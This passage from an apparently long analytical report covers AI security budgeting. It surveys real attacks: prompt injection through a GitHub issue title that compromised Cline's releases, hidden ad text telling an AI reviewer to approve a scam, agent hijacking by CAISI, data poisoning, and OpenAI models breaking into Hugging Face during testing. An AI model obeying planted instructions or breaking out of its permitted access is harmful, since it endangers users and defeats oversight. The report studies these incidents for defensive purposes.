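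Such divided testing can miss attacks like one demonstrated on ChatGPT Agent. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new flaws that, under certain conditions, let an attacker control an agent's session remotely and impersonate its user. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI combined conventional flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. The speed suggests that a developer can sometimes stop a combined attack quickly by fixing one of the conventional flaws, even if the model can still be manipulated.

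Ordinary monitoring also matters when the attacker is an AI system. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. Gleave sees the incident mainly as a failure of control and internal monitoring.

The argument that AI systems are like ordinary software is strongest for the ways attackers get into a company. It is weaker for attacks in which a model reads hostile text, because patching the server doesn't give the model a reliable way to separate instructions from data.

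### Where conventional rates apply

Before applying someone else's exploitation rate, a developer needs to know that it came from counts of similar flaws and attacks. Ordinary software has CVE numbers for individual flaws, standard categories of weakness, and a common severity scale. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) finds no widely accepted equivalent for AI. Without one, nobody can calculate what share of known jailbreaks attackers use, or tell whether two companies have reported the same jailbreak.

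Many reports never reach a public list. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found that 36% of 264 companies had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that most leading labs exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some reports, but their main programs require researchers to maintain confidentiality even after the company has fixed the problem.

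Sinha and colleagues suggest treating each unpatchable weakness as a class and each specific way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability. That would make the counts more consistent, but jailbreaks still wouldn't be comparable to software bugs, because an attacker can phrase a request in unlimited ways.

For now, a developer can use conventional rates for some of its assets but needs its own tests for others.

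| What the developer is protecting | How well conventional rates describe the risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Email, laptops, source code and cloud accounts | Well | The products and the ways in are the same as at other companies |
| Stored training data | Well for theft and deletion | It sits on ordinary servers |
| Model weights | Fairly well for how intruders get in, poorly for how often they try and how much they could take | The servers are ordinary, but the file may attract states and is unusually valuable |
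| The software and access keys around an agent | Fairly well | The flaws are familiar, but an attacker may reach them by fooling the model |
| An agent's response to text from strangers | Poorly | Success depends on the model, its tools and the number of attempts |
| A model's refusals | Poorly | Nobody keeps a shared count of jailbreaks, and one fix may not stop the next |
| Training data gathered from the public web | Poorly for poisoning | A few hundred documents may be enough, and the effect can stay hidden |
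| Abilities that a rival can copy from a model's answers | Poorly | The rival uses the ordinary service, so there may be no flaw to count |

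## How well earlier research foresaw real attacks

A developer with no usable figure for how often its agents or training data are attacked has to rely on someone's judgment about which attacks will come. Researchers have published such judgments about machine learning for about 20 years, so their accuracy can be checked. The research helps only if it identifies the right attacks and defenders use the warning to prepare.

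### Seven predicted attacks

The "described" column lists the first publication that explained each attack clearly enough for a defender to act. Most of the attacks derive from earlier ones.

| Attack | Described | Malicious use | Harm seen | Was a defense ready? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images altered too slightly for people to notice | 2013 | No confirmed case | None known | Partly, but few companies used it |
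| Data poisoning | By 2006 | 2016–2017, against a chatbot and a spam filter | Offensive posts | No |
| Model extraction | 2016 | By late 2024, according to US agencies | Copying on a huge scale, at unknown cost | Partly |
| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | Attempts by late 2025, a successful attack in February 2026 | Unwanted software in about 4,000 downloads | Yes, but the victim hadn't applied it |
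| Intrusions run largely by AI | 2016–2018 | September 2025 | Break-ins at a few of about 30 targets | Ordinary network defenses |
| Spectre | January 2018 | No well-documented case | None known | Partial fixes at disclosure |
| Lookup injection in Java (Log4Shell) | August 2016 | December 2021 | Mass exploitation | Partly |

In 2008, one team showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of a spam filter's training messages could make the filter useless. In 2016, Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages, partly by feeding it such messages and partly by telling it to repeat them. Google later reported at least four large attempts, starting in late 2017, to teach Gmail's filter that spam was legitimate mail. Nobody has publicly confirmed that an attacker planted a backdoor in a leading language model, the kind of poisoning that matters most to AI developers today.

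Researchers anticipated AI-run intrusions in stages. In 2016, the US defense research agency DARPA held a contest in which seven computer systems attacked one another's software without human help. Two years later, 26 authors warned in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that AI would take over much of the labor of hacking. The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November fits the warning well.

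The most detailed prediction is about prompt injection. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, traced the attack to the mixing of data and instructions, and called it "indirect" because the attacker never talks to the model. They demonstrated it on Bing's new chatbot and on test applications, and predicted data theft, fraud, break-ins through the model's tools, biased summaries and worms that spread from one email assistant to the next. They also expected the attack to attract criminals because it required little skill.

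For more than a year, criminals showed little interest in prompt injection. In 2024, the security company Kaspersky searched the web and its own collections of spam and scam pages for wording typical of these attacks. Securelist's *What is prompt injection?* reports that the injections came from job applicants, advertisers, protesters and jokers, and that none of the spam or scam pages used one maliciously. In late 2025, the security company Palo Alto Networks found a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with hidden text telling an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* reports no confirmed case of this trick working on a real ad checker.

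The successful attack in the table hit Cline, a coding assistant with millions of installations. In December 2025, its maintainers set up an agent that read every new issue in Cline's GitHub repository and could run commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan showed in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) that an instruction in an issue's title could make the agent install an attacker's package. The package could then tamper with stored files that Cline's release process reused, and steal the credentials for publishing new versions.

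On February 17, 2026, someone used a stolen credential to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says the only change was a line that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, and that the version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, which may include automated ones. The attacker could have used the same access to deliver malware.

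In the table, malicious use followed an attack's description by about three to ten years. Researchers predicted how attacks would work much better than when attackers would use them. In 2016, for example, a team collected answers from simple models offered by Amazon and BigML and used them to copy the models. Few people wanted to steal such models because they were cheap to build, so a company that spent heavily that year on preventing this kind of copying would have gained little.

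### Spectre and Log4Shell

Spectre exploits a shortcut that modern processors take to save time. A processor predicts which instructions come next and runs them before it can check the prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker can trigger a wrong prediction that makes the processor read secret data, then work out the secret by timing later memory reads.

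Researchers disclosed the problem to the main chipmakers in June 2017 and to the public in January 2018. Browser and operating system makers released partial fixes at about the same time, some of which slowed computers. Academics have since published many variants, but there is no well-documented case of criminals stealing data this way.

Log4Shell, a flaw in the free logging library Log4j, did far more damage despite having attracted much less research. Java programs can use a feature called JNDI to fetch an object from another server by name. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2016, Alvaro Muñoz and Oleksandr Mirosh showed that if an attacker controls the name, the program may fetch and run the attacker's code. Log4j, which a huge number of Java programs use, had been performing such lookups on the text of log messages since 2013. An attacker only had to get a program to log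 the right line of text, for example by entering it as a username.

No one publicly connected the two for more than five years. An engineer at Alibaba reported the flaw to Log4j's maintainers on November 24, 2021. Attackers were using it by December 1, and mass exploitation began when the flaw became public on December 9.

The 2016 talk had some effect. Oracle changed Java's default settings in 2017 and 2018 to block the simplest versions of the attack, but many servers ran older releases, and attackers found ways around the new settings. Log4Shell was a new flaw in an already well-known class. Searching the most popular Java libraries for lookups on untrusted text would probably have found it, at a much lower cost than inventing another new class of attack.

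### Why the record is hard to score

The lack of Spectre attacks may mean that researchers worried about the wrong thing, or that the fixes worked. When defenses work, predictions can look less accurate than they were. Suppose researchers predict 20 attacks, and attackers would use ten of them against unprepared victims. If defenders block ten of the 20, including five that attackers would have used, only the other five happen. The record then shows five correct predictions, even though the researchers were right about ten.

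Researchers could look at computers whose owners never installed the Spectre fixes. If attackers left those alone too, the fixes can't be the main reason for the lack of attacks. But a Spectre attack leaves no trace in ordinary logs, so this check could miss real cases.

Publication can also help cause the attack it describes. Khan reported the Cline flaw privately on January 1, 2026, tried repeatedly to reach the company, and published his findings on February 9. The unauthorized release came eight days later. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) asks whether this was "full disclosure gone wrong" and traces the break-in to a prompt injection in the title of a GitHub issue.

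The dates don't fit that explanation very well, because Khan had found signs of tampering in Cline's release process dating from as early as January 31. His research may still have helped the attacker. Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw* quotes him as saying that someone found his working demonstration in a test repository and used it against Cline.

Publication also got the flaw fixed. Cline had left Khan's report unanswered for 39 days, then removed the agent on the day his post appeared. It also tried to cancel the exposed credentials but deleted the wrong one, so the stolen credential still worked on February 17. The Cline case counts as a correct prediction, but Khan may also have supplied the attacker's method.

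The third difficulty is that people forget failed predictions. The seven attacks in the table are famous, so the share that came true is a poor guide to the success rate of attack research in general. Even within Greshake and colleagues' list, some predictions did better than others. Later searches of web pages and GitHub found attempts to steal data and secrets. They found no worm spreading between email assistants, but they didn't cover private email. A fairer test would follow every attack published in a given year.

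Mistaken doubts about a threat, such as Raff and colleagues' doubts about model extraction, are just as easy to forget. Securelist treated as a joke a prompt injection that told a model to delete every file on a computer, because giving a model both internet access and full control of a machine seemed too naive. The following year, Cline's agent came fairly close to that setup, with web access and the ability to run commands.

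### Did researchers study the wrong attacker?

Small changes to images have probably attracted more research than any other attack on AI, but that research has one of the table's weakest records of foreseeing real attacks. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of more than 8,000 papers on this and related problems by 2024.

Most of these papers use the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen image x and may add any change δ that satisfies

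‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

where the left side measures the size of the change (for example, the largest change to any one pixel) and ε is the limit. The defense succeeds if the model's answer stays the same for every permitted change.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that almost no real attacker is limited to undetectable changes. They looked for a product that could be attacked only that way and found none. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. Spammers design their images from scratch. An attacker who needs only one mistake can keep submitting ordinary images until the model gets one wrong, and many of the proposed defenses made this easier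 by increasing the model's error rate on ordinary images.

They also tested the best available defense for recognizing handwritten digits, which had withstood many attacks under the usual rules. It failed every time they changed only the background and left the digit perfectly readable. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also defeated it, typically within about six tries.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with part of it. He argued that the total number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can easily find and repeat them. A company should therefore estimate how often it will face an attacker. In one example from the paper, a hardened model was better than an ordinary one only if attackers following the standard rules were present at least 7.1% of the time. Goodfellow also thought small changes were a useful subject for basic research, but in *Defense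 Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) he reminded other researchers that the limit on δ "is not the real game."

Another reply is that it's fairer to judge a defense by the attacks it was designed to stop, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends. By that standard, Gilmer and colleagues didn't break the digit defense, but they showed that it would be of little use against an attacker who ignored the limit.

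Mangal and colleagues give a fuller defense of the research. They consider resistance to tiny changes in input a minimum requirement for any model used in a safety-critical job. For some models, researchers can prove that no change to a particular input within a set limit will alter the answer, and the proof covers attacks nobody has invented yet. Similar methods can handle some larger changes, such as rotating an image. But Mangal and colleagues concede that companies have not widely adopted these defenses and that the practical impact of the research is unclear.

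Gilmer and colleagues have been right so far about what attackers do, but the research still had useful side effects. By 2018, two groups of papers had shown that 18 published defenses were weaker than reported, largely by adapting attacks to them. Nasr and colleagues later used the same approach to expose weak defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Researchers also adapted the methods for finding small image changes to search for jailbreaks automatically. These benefits probably didn't require thousands of papers.

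### More papers on attacks than on defenses

Anticipatory research can't protect anyone if it produces only attacks. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, published in May 2026, Youqian Zhang classified the works cited in 16 review papers on AI security and privacy. Zhang assigned each work to one category by its main contribution, based on its title, the review's description and, if necessary, its abstract. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

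The imbalance was larger at security conferences and journals (189 attack papers and 90 defense papers) than at AI ones (332 and 297). Zhang suggests that attacks are easier to publish. An attack needs to break only one system under favorable conditions, but reviewers expect a defense to work on many systems and against attackers who adapt.

The ratio of attack papers to defense papers depends heavily on which reviews are in the sample. Counting duplicates, the 16 reviews cited 787 attack papers and 563 defense papers, a ratio of 1.40. Leaving out the one review of attacks on models whose internals the attacker can't see lowers the ratio to 1.10. Leaving out only the review of provable defenses raises it to 1.92.

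Zhang also examined 21 other surveys and found an average of 2.15 attack papers per defense paper among the 15 that had a usable ratio. But averaging ratios exaggerates the difference. If one survey cites five attack papers for every defense paper and another does the reverse, the average is 2.6, even though the two together may cite equal numbers of each.

These counts cover only the work reviewers chose to cite, which may differ from what the whole field produced. Recent work is underrepresented because reviews take time to write. Companies also keep many of their defenses private, as Zhang acknowledges. The shortage may be more in deploying defenses than in inventing them. The counts are decent evidence that academics favor attacks, but they don't measure how many of the 644 attacks anyone later used or how many of the 518 defenses anyone installed.

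### What experts wanted to fund

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers where new funding would do the most good. Of the 515 people invited, 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated some of 105 research areas from 1 to 5 on two questions: whether solving the area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage), and whether spending $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Multiplying an area's two average ratings gave its score out of 25. Only 76 areas received enough ratings to be ranked.

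| Rank | Area | Score | Ratings per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Overseeing and monitoring agents | 19.70 | 9 |
| 5 | Testing hacking ability | 19.13 | 4 |
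| 36 | Defending against poisoning and backdoors | 14.06 | 4 |
| 44 | Access control and secure interfaces | 13.06 | 4 |
| 51 | Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injection | 12.19 | 4 |
| 65 | Resisting small changes to inputs | 9.75 | 4 |

Most of the top-ranked items involve measuring what models can do. Measuring hacking ability looks like a good choice, since Anthropic detected the AI-run espionage campaign about six months after the survey closed. The low rank for prompt injection isn't necessarily a failed prediction, because the Cline attack caused far less harm than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Access control scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for progress, which suggests respondents considered it vital but too big a job for $10 million.

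Small differences in rank mean very little with so few ratings. Four people rated jailbreaks and prompt injection. If one of them had given two more points on each question, the area's score would have risen from 12.19 to 15.94, moving it from 51st to a tie for 21st. Respondents also chose which areas to rate, and may have favored their own.

### Which warnings led to defenses

The most useful predictions identified a basic weakness in a type of product that companies were already building. Greshake and colleagues did this for applications that read web pages, and Muñoz and Mirosh did it for Java lookups. Both attacks were easy to carry out, so the predictions didn't depend on attackers having unusual skill or patience. The research on small image changes assumed attackers would choose a difficult method when easier ones were available. The 2018 warning about AI-run hacking was correct but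 too general to help a company decide what to build.

Spectre is the clearest case of early warning leading to early defense. A handful of chipmakers and software companies were plainly responsible for the fixes and had about seven months to prepare. Oracle fixed part of the problem with Java lookups, but nobody was responsible for checking every library that used the feature. The warning about prompt injection eventually led researchers to develop strong designs such as CaMeL, which they published almost a year before the attack on Cline.

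Simpler defenses would have been enough for Cline. Khan recommended preventing the agent from running commands or editing files, and preventing the release process from reusing stored files that other processes could change. Engineers could have done both when they set up the agent, almost three years after Greshake and colleagues published their warning. This is a reason for developers to search their own products for each newly discovered weakness, and to make a specific person responsible for fixing what they find.

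## Calculating a split

Researchers have been better at predicting how attacks will work than when they will happen, so a developer has to set its budget without knowing how likely a new attack is. A simple model shows how much that uncertainty matters and how much the developer should pay to reduce it.

### A two-part model

Suppose a developer has a budget B. It spends x on defending against documented attacks and the rest, B − x, on anticipating attacks that nobody has yet carried out. Its expected loss for the year is

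A·exp(−a·x) + C·exp(−b·(B − x))

A is the loss the developer would expect from documented attacks if it spent nothing on them, and C is the corresponding loss from unseen attacks. The rates a and b measure how quickly spending reduces each loss. The exponential function, exp, gives diminishing returns because each extra million spent removes the same fraction of the remaining loss.

At the best split, the last dollar prevents the same amount of loss on either side. Otherwise the developer could do better by moving a dollar across. That condition is

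a·A·exp(−a·x) = b·C·exp(−b·(B − x))

and solving it for x gives

x* = [ln(aA / bC) + bB] / (a + b)

If the result is above B, the whole budget should go to documented attacks, and if it is below 0, all of it should go to anticipating new ones.

The figures in this example are invented, and amounts are in millions of dollars. The budget is 10, and documented attacks would cost 12 if the developer ignored them. With a = 0.3, each million spent on documented attacks removes about 26% of the remaining loss. With b = 0.1, each million spent on anticipation removes about 10%. The unseen attack would cost 500, so C is 500 times its probability.

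| Chance of the unseen attack this year | Documented attacks | Anticipation | Expected loss after spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 10 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 2% | 5.7 | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 8.3 | 29.0 |
| Either 0.2% or 10%, equally likely | 3.4 | 6.6 | 17.5 |

At 0.2%, C is only 1, and the first dollar of anticipation prevents 10 cents of loss. The last dollar of the budget still prevents about 18 cents when it goes to documented attacks, so they get everything. (The formula gives 11.5, which is more than the developer has.)

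At 2%, C is 10 and the split is fairly even. The last dollar on each side prevents about 65 cents of loss.

At 10%, C is 50. The first dollar spent on anticipation then prevents $5 of loss, compared with $3.60 for the first dollar spent defending against documented attacks. Anticipation gets most of the money even though it removes a smaller fraction of the loss per dollar.

In the last row, the developer should use the average probability, 5.1%, which gives a split of 3.4. That is well below 5.8, the midpoint between the best splits for 0.2% and 10%, because preparing too little for a likely disaster is a worse mistake than preparing too much for an unlikely one.

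Each time the estimated probability doubles, the optimal split shifts ln 2 / (a + b), or about $1.7 million, from documented attacks to anticipation. An estimate that is off by a factor of ten therefore misallocates more than half the budget. In this example, b matters less. At a probability of 2%, halving b raises x* from 5.7 to 7.1, and doubling it lowers x* to 5.2.

Precision matters less than these formulas make it seem. If the true probability is 2%, dividing the budget equally raises the expected loss by only about $70,000, compared with $1.9 million for spending everything on documented attacks and $7 million for spending everything on anticipation. A developer mainly needs to avoid the extremes, unless it has good evidence that the probability is very low (below about 0.36% with these figures) or very high (above about 20%).

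The model leaves out attack-independent defenses, which reduce both losses. At these rates, the next dollar would be better spent on such a defense than on either alternative if the defense reduced both losses by more than about 7.5% per million dollars.

### What it is worth to learn the probability

The developer that thinks 0.2% and 10% are equally likely has an expected loss of $17.5 million if it chooses now. If it could learn the true figure first, it would lose $1.6 million or $29.0 million with equal probability, an average of $15.3 million. The information is therefore worth at most the difference, about $2.2 million.

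The developer should usually pay less than that, for two reasons. If the money comes out of the same $10 million, less is left for defense, and the break-even price falls to about $1.7 million. Real studies are also sometimes wrong. A study that is right four times out of five is worth only about $600,000, because the developer still has to hedge whatever the result. It would spend $5.5 million on documented attacks after a reassuring result and $2.2 million after an alarming one.

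Information is worth nothing if it can't change the decision. A developer unsure whether the figure is 0.1% or 0.3% would spend everything on documented attacks either way, so it shouldn't pay to find out which is right.

Security work before a product's release can be valuable for the same reason. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) models secure engineering as a way to reduce the defender's uncertainty about vulnerabilities and raise the attacker's costs. A red-team exercise on a new agent may therefore be worth its cost even if the team fixes nothing, as long as the result changes how the developer spends the rest of its budget.

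### How much to spend in total

The two-part model takes the budget as given. In the best-known result on how large a security budget should be, Gordon and Loeb found that, under certain assumptions, a company should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss it would otherwise expect (*The Economics of Information Security Investment*, 2002).

The exponential model shows where the number comes from. Let E be the expected loss without any new spending and k the rate at which spending reduces it. The company should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of loss:

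k·E·exp(−k·z) = 1, so z = ln(kE) / k

That amount is ln(kE) / (kE) of the expected loss. This fraction reaches its maximum of 1/e when kE equals e, about 2.72. It is smaller when security spending is less effective, because little of it is worth buying, and when spending is more effective, because a small amount is enough.

By this rule, the $10 million budget in the earlier example was the wrong size. If the unseen attack has a 2% chance, the total expected loss is $22 million, and 37% of that is $8.1 million, less than the budget. A developer that could keep its unspent money would then spend only $4.3 million, all on documented attacks. If the chance is 10%, the ideal budget is about $20 million. The split and the size of the budget therefore depend on the same uncertain probability.

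Gordon and Loeb proved the limit for two families of formulas relating spending to the chance of a breach. They assumed the following:

- The company faces one threat and makes one decision, with no later rounds.
- It cares only about the average outcome, so it treats a certain loss of $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $100 million as equally bad.
- Spending has no fixed costs, because the company already has some security in place.
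- The attacker doesn't respond to what the company spends.
- The loss is not catastrophic.

The last assumption excludes some of the losses that concern AI developers most. Gordon and Loeb write that their model is not intended for protecting national assets, and that a company facing an immense loss would sensibly spend more to avoid the risk.

The limit also depends on the formulas. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a case that meets all of the model's mathematical conditions, yet the best spending approaches 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition, the best spending could come arbitrarily close to 100%. His cases involve threats that a company can remove completely for a fixed sum. If a $9 million project steadily reduces a $10 million expected loss to zero, the company should pay for the whole project. *Investing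 in Cybersecurity* notes that two mathematicians, Lelarge and Baryshnikov, later extended the 37% rule to many other formulas, so it holds often but not always.

*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that when the attacker also chooses how much to invest, the defender should generally spend substantially more than Gordon and Loeb's model predicts. More capable AI may raise the defender's best level of spending further. In the model from *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), the best security spending per unit of deployment is √(λθ) − 1, where λ measures the loss from a breach and θ the AI system's capability. If λθ rises from 4 to 9, that spending doubles.

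*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) nonetheless applies the rule to AI agents, advising companies to spend no more than a third of the expected harm on controlling them. This advice is too confident for an agent that could cause a catastrophic loss. The rule is more useful as a warning against overspending to prevent ordinary losses. A developer that spends $5 million a year to prevent $6 million of fraud is probably spending too much.

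Gordon and Loeb's less famous result, which may be more useful for AI, is that some highly vulnerable assets are so expensive to protect that a company should spend nothing on them. This holds in one of their two families of formulas. In their example, with a potential loss of $400,000, spending is worthwhile only if an attack would succeed between roughly 10% and 70% of the time. An assistant that almost any planted instruction can fool may also be too expensive to protect. If so, the developer would do better to remove its access to private files than to keep training it to resist.

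### When it makes sense to wait

The models so far allow only one decision. In practice, a developer can see which attacks happen and then spend more on stopping them. In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Böhme and Moore (2010) worked out when a company should deliberately delay some defenses.

In the model, a defender owns an asset worth $1 million that earns 5% a round and faces 25 possible threats, each with its own defense. In every round, the defender chooses which defenses to buy, and the attacker then uses the cheapest remaining attack if it's profitable. The attacker knows what each attack costs, but the defender has only estimates. The more uncertain those estimates are, the more likely the defender is to buy the wrong defenses.

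| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defenses bought if the defender can act only once | Rounds with an attack | Initial defenses if the defender can add more later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At moderate uncertainty, a defender who can add defenses later starts with fewer and suffers more attacks. The return on security spending still rises from 31% to 53%, because less of the money goes to defenses that attackers never test. At high uncertainty, a defender with only one chance to choose defenses gives up on protection, while one who can add them later still protects against the most obvious threats and lets attacks reveal the others.

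British banks learned about their weak points this way. After they introduced cards with chips and PINs, fraud in shops fell as expected. Criminals then moved faster than the banks had predicted to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card. Many banks responded by giving customers card readers for online payments.

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) reaches a similar conclusion assuming a more hostile attacker. It describes a company's systems as a map of steps an attacker can take, such as getting from a web server to the database behind it. Money spent defending a step makes that step more expensive for the attacker. The attacker knows how the defender has divided the budget, but the defender doesn't know a step exists until the attacker uses it.

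Their reactive defender starts with no defenses at all. After each attack, it moves some of the budget toward the steps the attacker used, with more going to steps that are easier to defend. It takes all past attacks into account, so it doesn't throw everything at the latest one. Barth and colleagues compare it with the best fixed plan that a defender with perfect knowledge of the system could have made. The attacker's average profit per attack is higher against the reactive defender, but by no more than

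B·√(ln E / 2T) + B·(ln E + w) / T

Here B is the defender's budget, E is the number of possible steps, T is the number of attacks so far, and w is an average that reflects how easy the steps are to defend. With 100 steps and w = 1, the gap is at most 21% of the budget after 100 attacks and 5% after 1,000. After ten attacks, the limit is larger than the budget, so it guarantees almost nothing.

A reactive defender can even do better than a real planner, who lacks perfect knowledge. Suppose 20 systems look equally attractive but only one holds anything attackers want. A planner who doesn't know which one it is will spread the budget over all 20, whereas a reactive defender will soon see where the attacks go.

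The two models differ mainly in how the defender begins. Böhme and Moore's defender uses rough knowledge of attack costs to buy some protection at the start, while Barth and colleagues' defender has no such knowledge and buys nothing until the first attack. An AI developer is closer to Böhme and Moore's defender, since it knows a lot about documented attacks, and it should not leave itself open to those attacks just to see whether someone will use them.

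### What waiting requires

Barth and colleagues say their result requires that the defender can move money without penalty and that no single attack is catastrophic. It also requires the defender to see how each attack happened.

A developer can reassign engineers in a week, but it can't turn a half-built data center into a different defense. Böhme and Moore found that when defenses require a large initial investment, a moderately uncertain defender should buy more of them at the start. This finding supports starting early on slow projects such as secure chips.

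Waiting also costs more when attacks come in bursts. In *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) assume that each attack temporarily raises the chance of another, for example because other criminals copy it. In one of their simulations, follow-on attacks raise the long-run total to 2.5 times what it would be without them. They found that a defender who increases spending as a burst begins does significantly better than one who follows a fixed plan. To do that, a developer needs a reserve it can spend within days.

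Reacting works only if repairs accumulate. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that repeated testing and repair will eventually cover every attack on a fixed list if each unsolved attack keeps some minimum chance of discovery, each repair works, and later updates don't undo it. If the list has N attacks and each has at least a chance ε of discovery per round, the defender will have covered them all with probability 1 − δ after

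ln(N / δ) / ε rounds

For 1,000 attacks, a 5% chance of discovery and 99% confidence, that is 231 rounds. All three conditions may not hold for AI models, because retraining may not fix the flaw, later fine-tuning can undo a repair, and new tools keep adding attacks to the list. Majumdar and Chavan show that when the list is growing, a defender may eventually cover each attack but never have all of them covered at the same time.

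### Why a permanent loss changes the answer

Böhme and Moore's results depend on the size of the loss. In their example, a successful attack costs $25,000, half of what the asset earns in a round, so even a defender who gives up and suffers an attack in every round still makes money. Waiting is attractive partly because learning from an attack costs the defender so little.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer has five possible weak points, each of which costs $1 million to close, and that attackers will use two of them. Closing all five costs $5 million. Waiting means suffering two attacks and then paying for two repairs. If each attack costs h million, waiting is cheaper when

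2(h + 1) < 5

which means that each attack must cost less than $1.5 million. Abuse of free accounts might meet that condition. The theft of weights worth $500 million doesn't come close.

Barth and colleagues acknowledge that reactive defense is unsuited to catastrophic attacks because the defender gets no "next round" in which to apply what it learned. Their guarantee becomes useful only after many attacks, and a developer can lose a model's weights in the first one. Spies may also leave no evidence of the route they took, in which case the developer loses the weights without learning which route to defend.

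Faster repair doesn't solve this problem. In numerical experiments, Majumdar and Chavan found that it can shorten the time an attacker spends in a system without making a break-in less likely. A thief may need only enough time to copy a file.

For permanent losses, then, the developer has to estimate a probability in advance, because it can't rely on experience to correct a bad guess.

### Estimating the chance of something new

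A statistical method from the Second World War offers one way to make the estimate. According to *STADS* (2018), which applies the method to software testing, Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes. It is now called the Good–Turing estimate, after Turing and his colleague I. J. Good:

chance that the next incident is of a new type = types seen exactly once / all incidents

Suppose a developer has recorded 20 incidents:

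| Type | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 9 |
| Stolen credentials | 6 |
| Malicious software packages | 3 |
| Poisoned training file | 1 |
| Leak through a shared graphics chip | 1 |

Two types appear only once, so the estimate is 2/20, or 10%. If someone had hidden one of the 20 incidents at random and shown the developer the other 19, the hidden one would have been of an unfamiliar type 10% of the time. The next incident should be about as likely to be unfamiliar.

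To use this in the two-part model, the developer needs two more numbers. If it expects four incidents a year, one in ten of them is of a new type, and one in 20 of those causes a $500 million loss, the annual chance of such a loss is about 4 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 2%. The developer can get the first two figures from the record, but the third is still a guess.

Even the 10% is very uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a mathematical guarantee on the error. With N incidents and 95% confidence, the estimate is within

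1/N + 2.42·√(ln 80 / N)

of the true figure. For 20 incidents, that comes to more than 1, so it rules out nothing. For 1,000 incidents it is about 16 percentage points, and for the 6,639 incidents that OWASP was able to classify, about 6. Typical errors are smaller than these limits, but a single developer's record will rarely be enough.

The estimate also depends on how the developer categorizes incidents. If it divided the nine prompt injections into five by email, three on web pages and one in an image, three types would appear only once and the estimate would rise to 15%. If it put both one-off incidents under "other," the estimate would drop to zero.

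More seriously, the method assumes that attacks are independent draws from a fixed population, but attackers watch one another and respond to defenses. If 50 criminals copy a new attack within a week, the record contains 50 cases of it, and it no longer counts as a type seen once. A spy who saves a method for a better target keeps it out of the record. When a developer blocks the common attacks, the next attack is more likely to be unfamiliar, but the old record stays the same.

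In software testing, a fuzzer that learns from its results gradually gets better at finding a given bug. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for non-learning fuzzers substantially understate the remaining risk when the fuzzer learns. (This is Marcel Böhme, not Rainer Böhme of the weakest-link model.) An engineer who relied on those estimators might stop testing when the job needed orders of magnitude more time. Attackers learn too, so estimates of remaining risk based on past incidents may also be too low.

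Incidents with several new features cause the opposite error. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), one unusual test run reaches about a thousand new parts of a program, and the usual formula gives an impossible probability of 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one part seen only once, which gives 3 out of 100. A developer should likewise count an intrusion that uses six new techniques as one new incident.

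The Good–Turing estimate is therefore best used as a check on intuition. If a developer believes new types of attack are almost impossible, but a fifth of its incidents are each the only one of their type, it should reconsider.

### A procedure for budgeting

Take the developer from the beginning, with $20 million and five things to protect. It could set its budget in the following steps:

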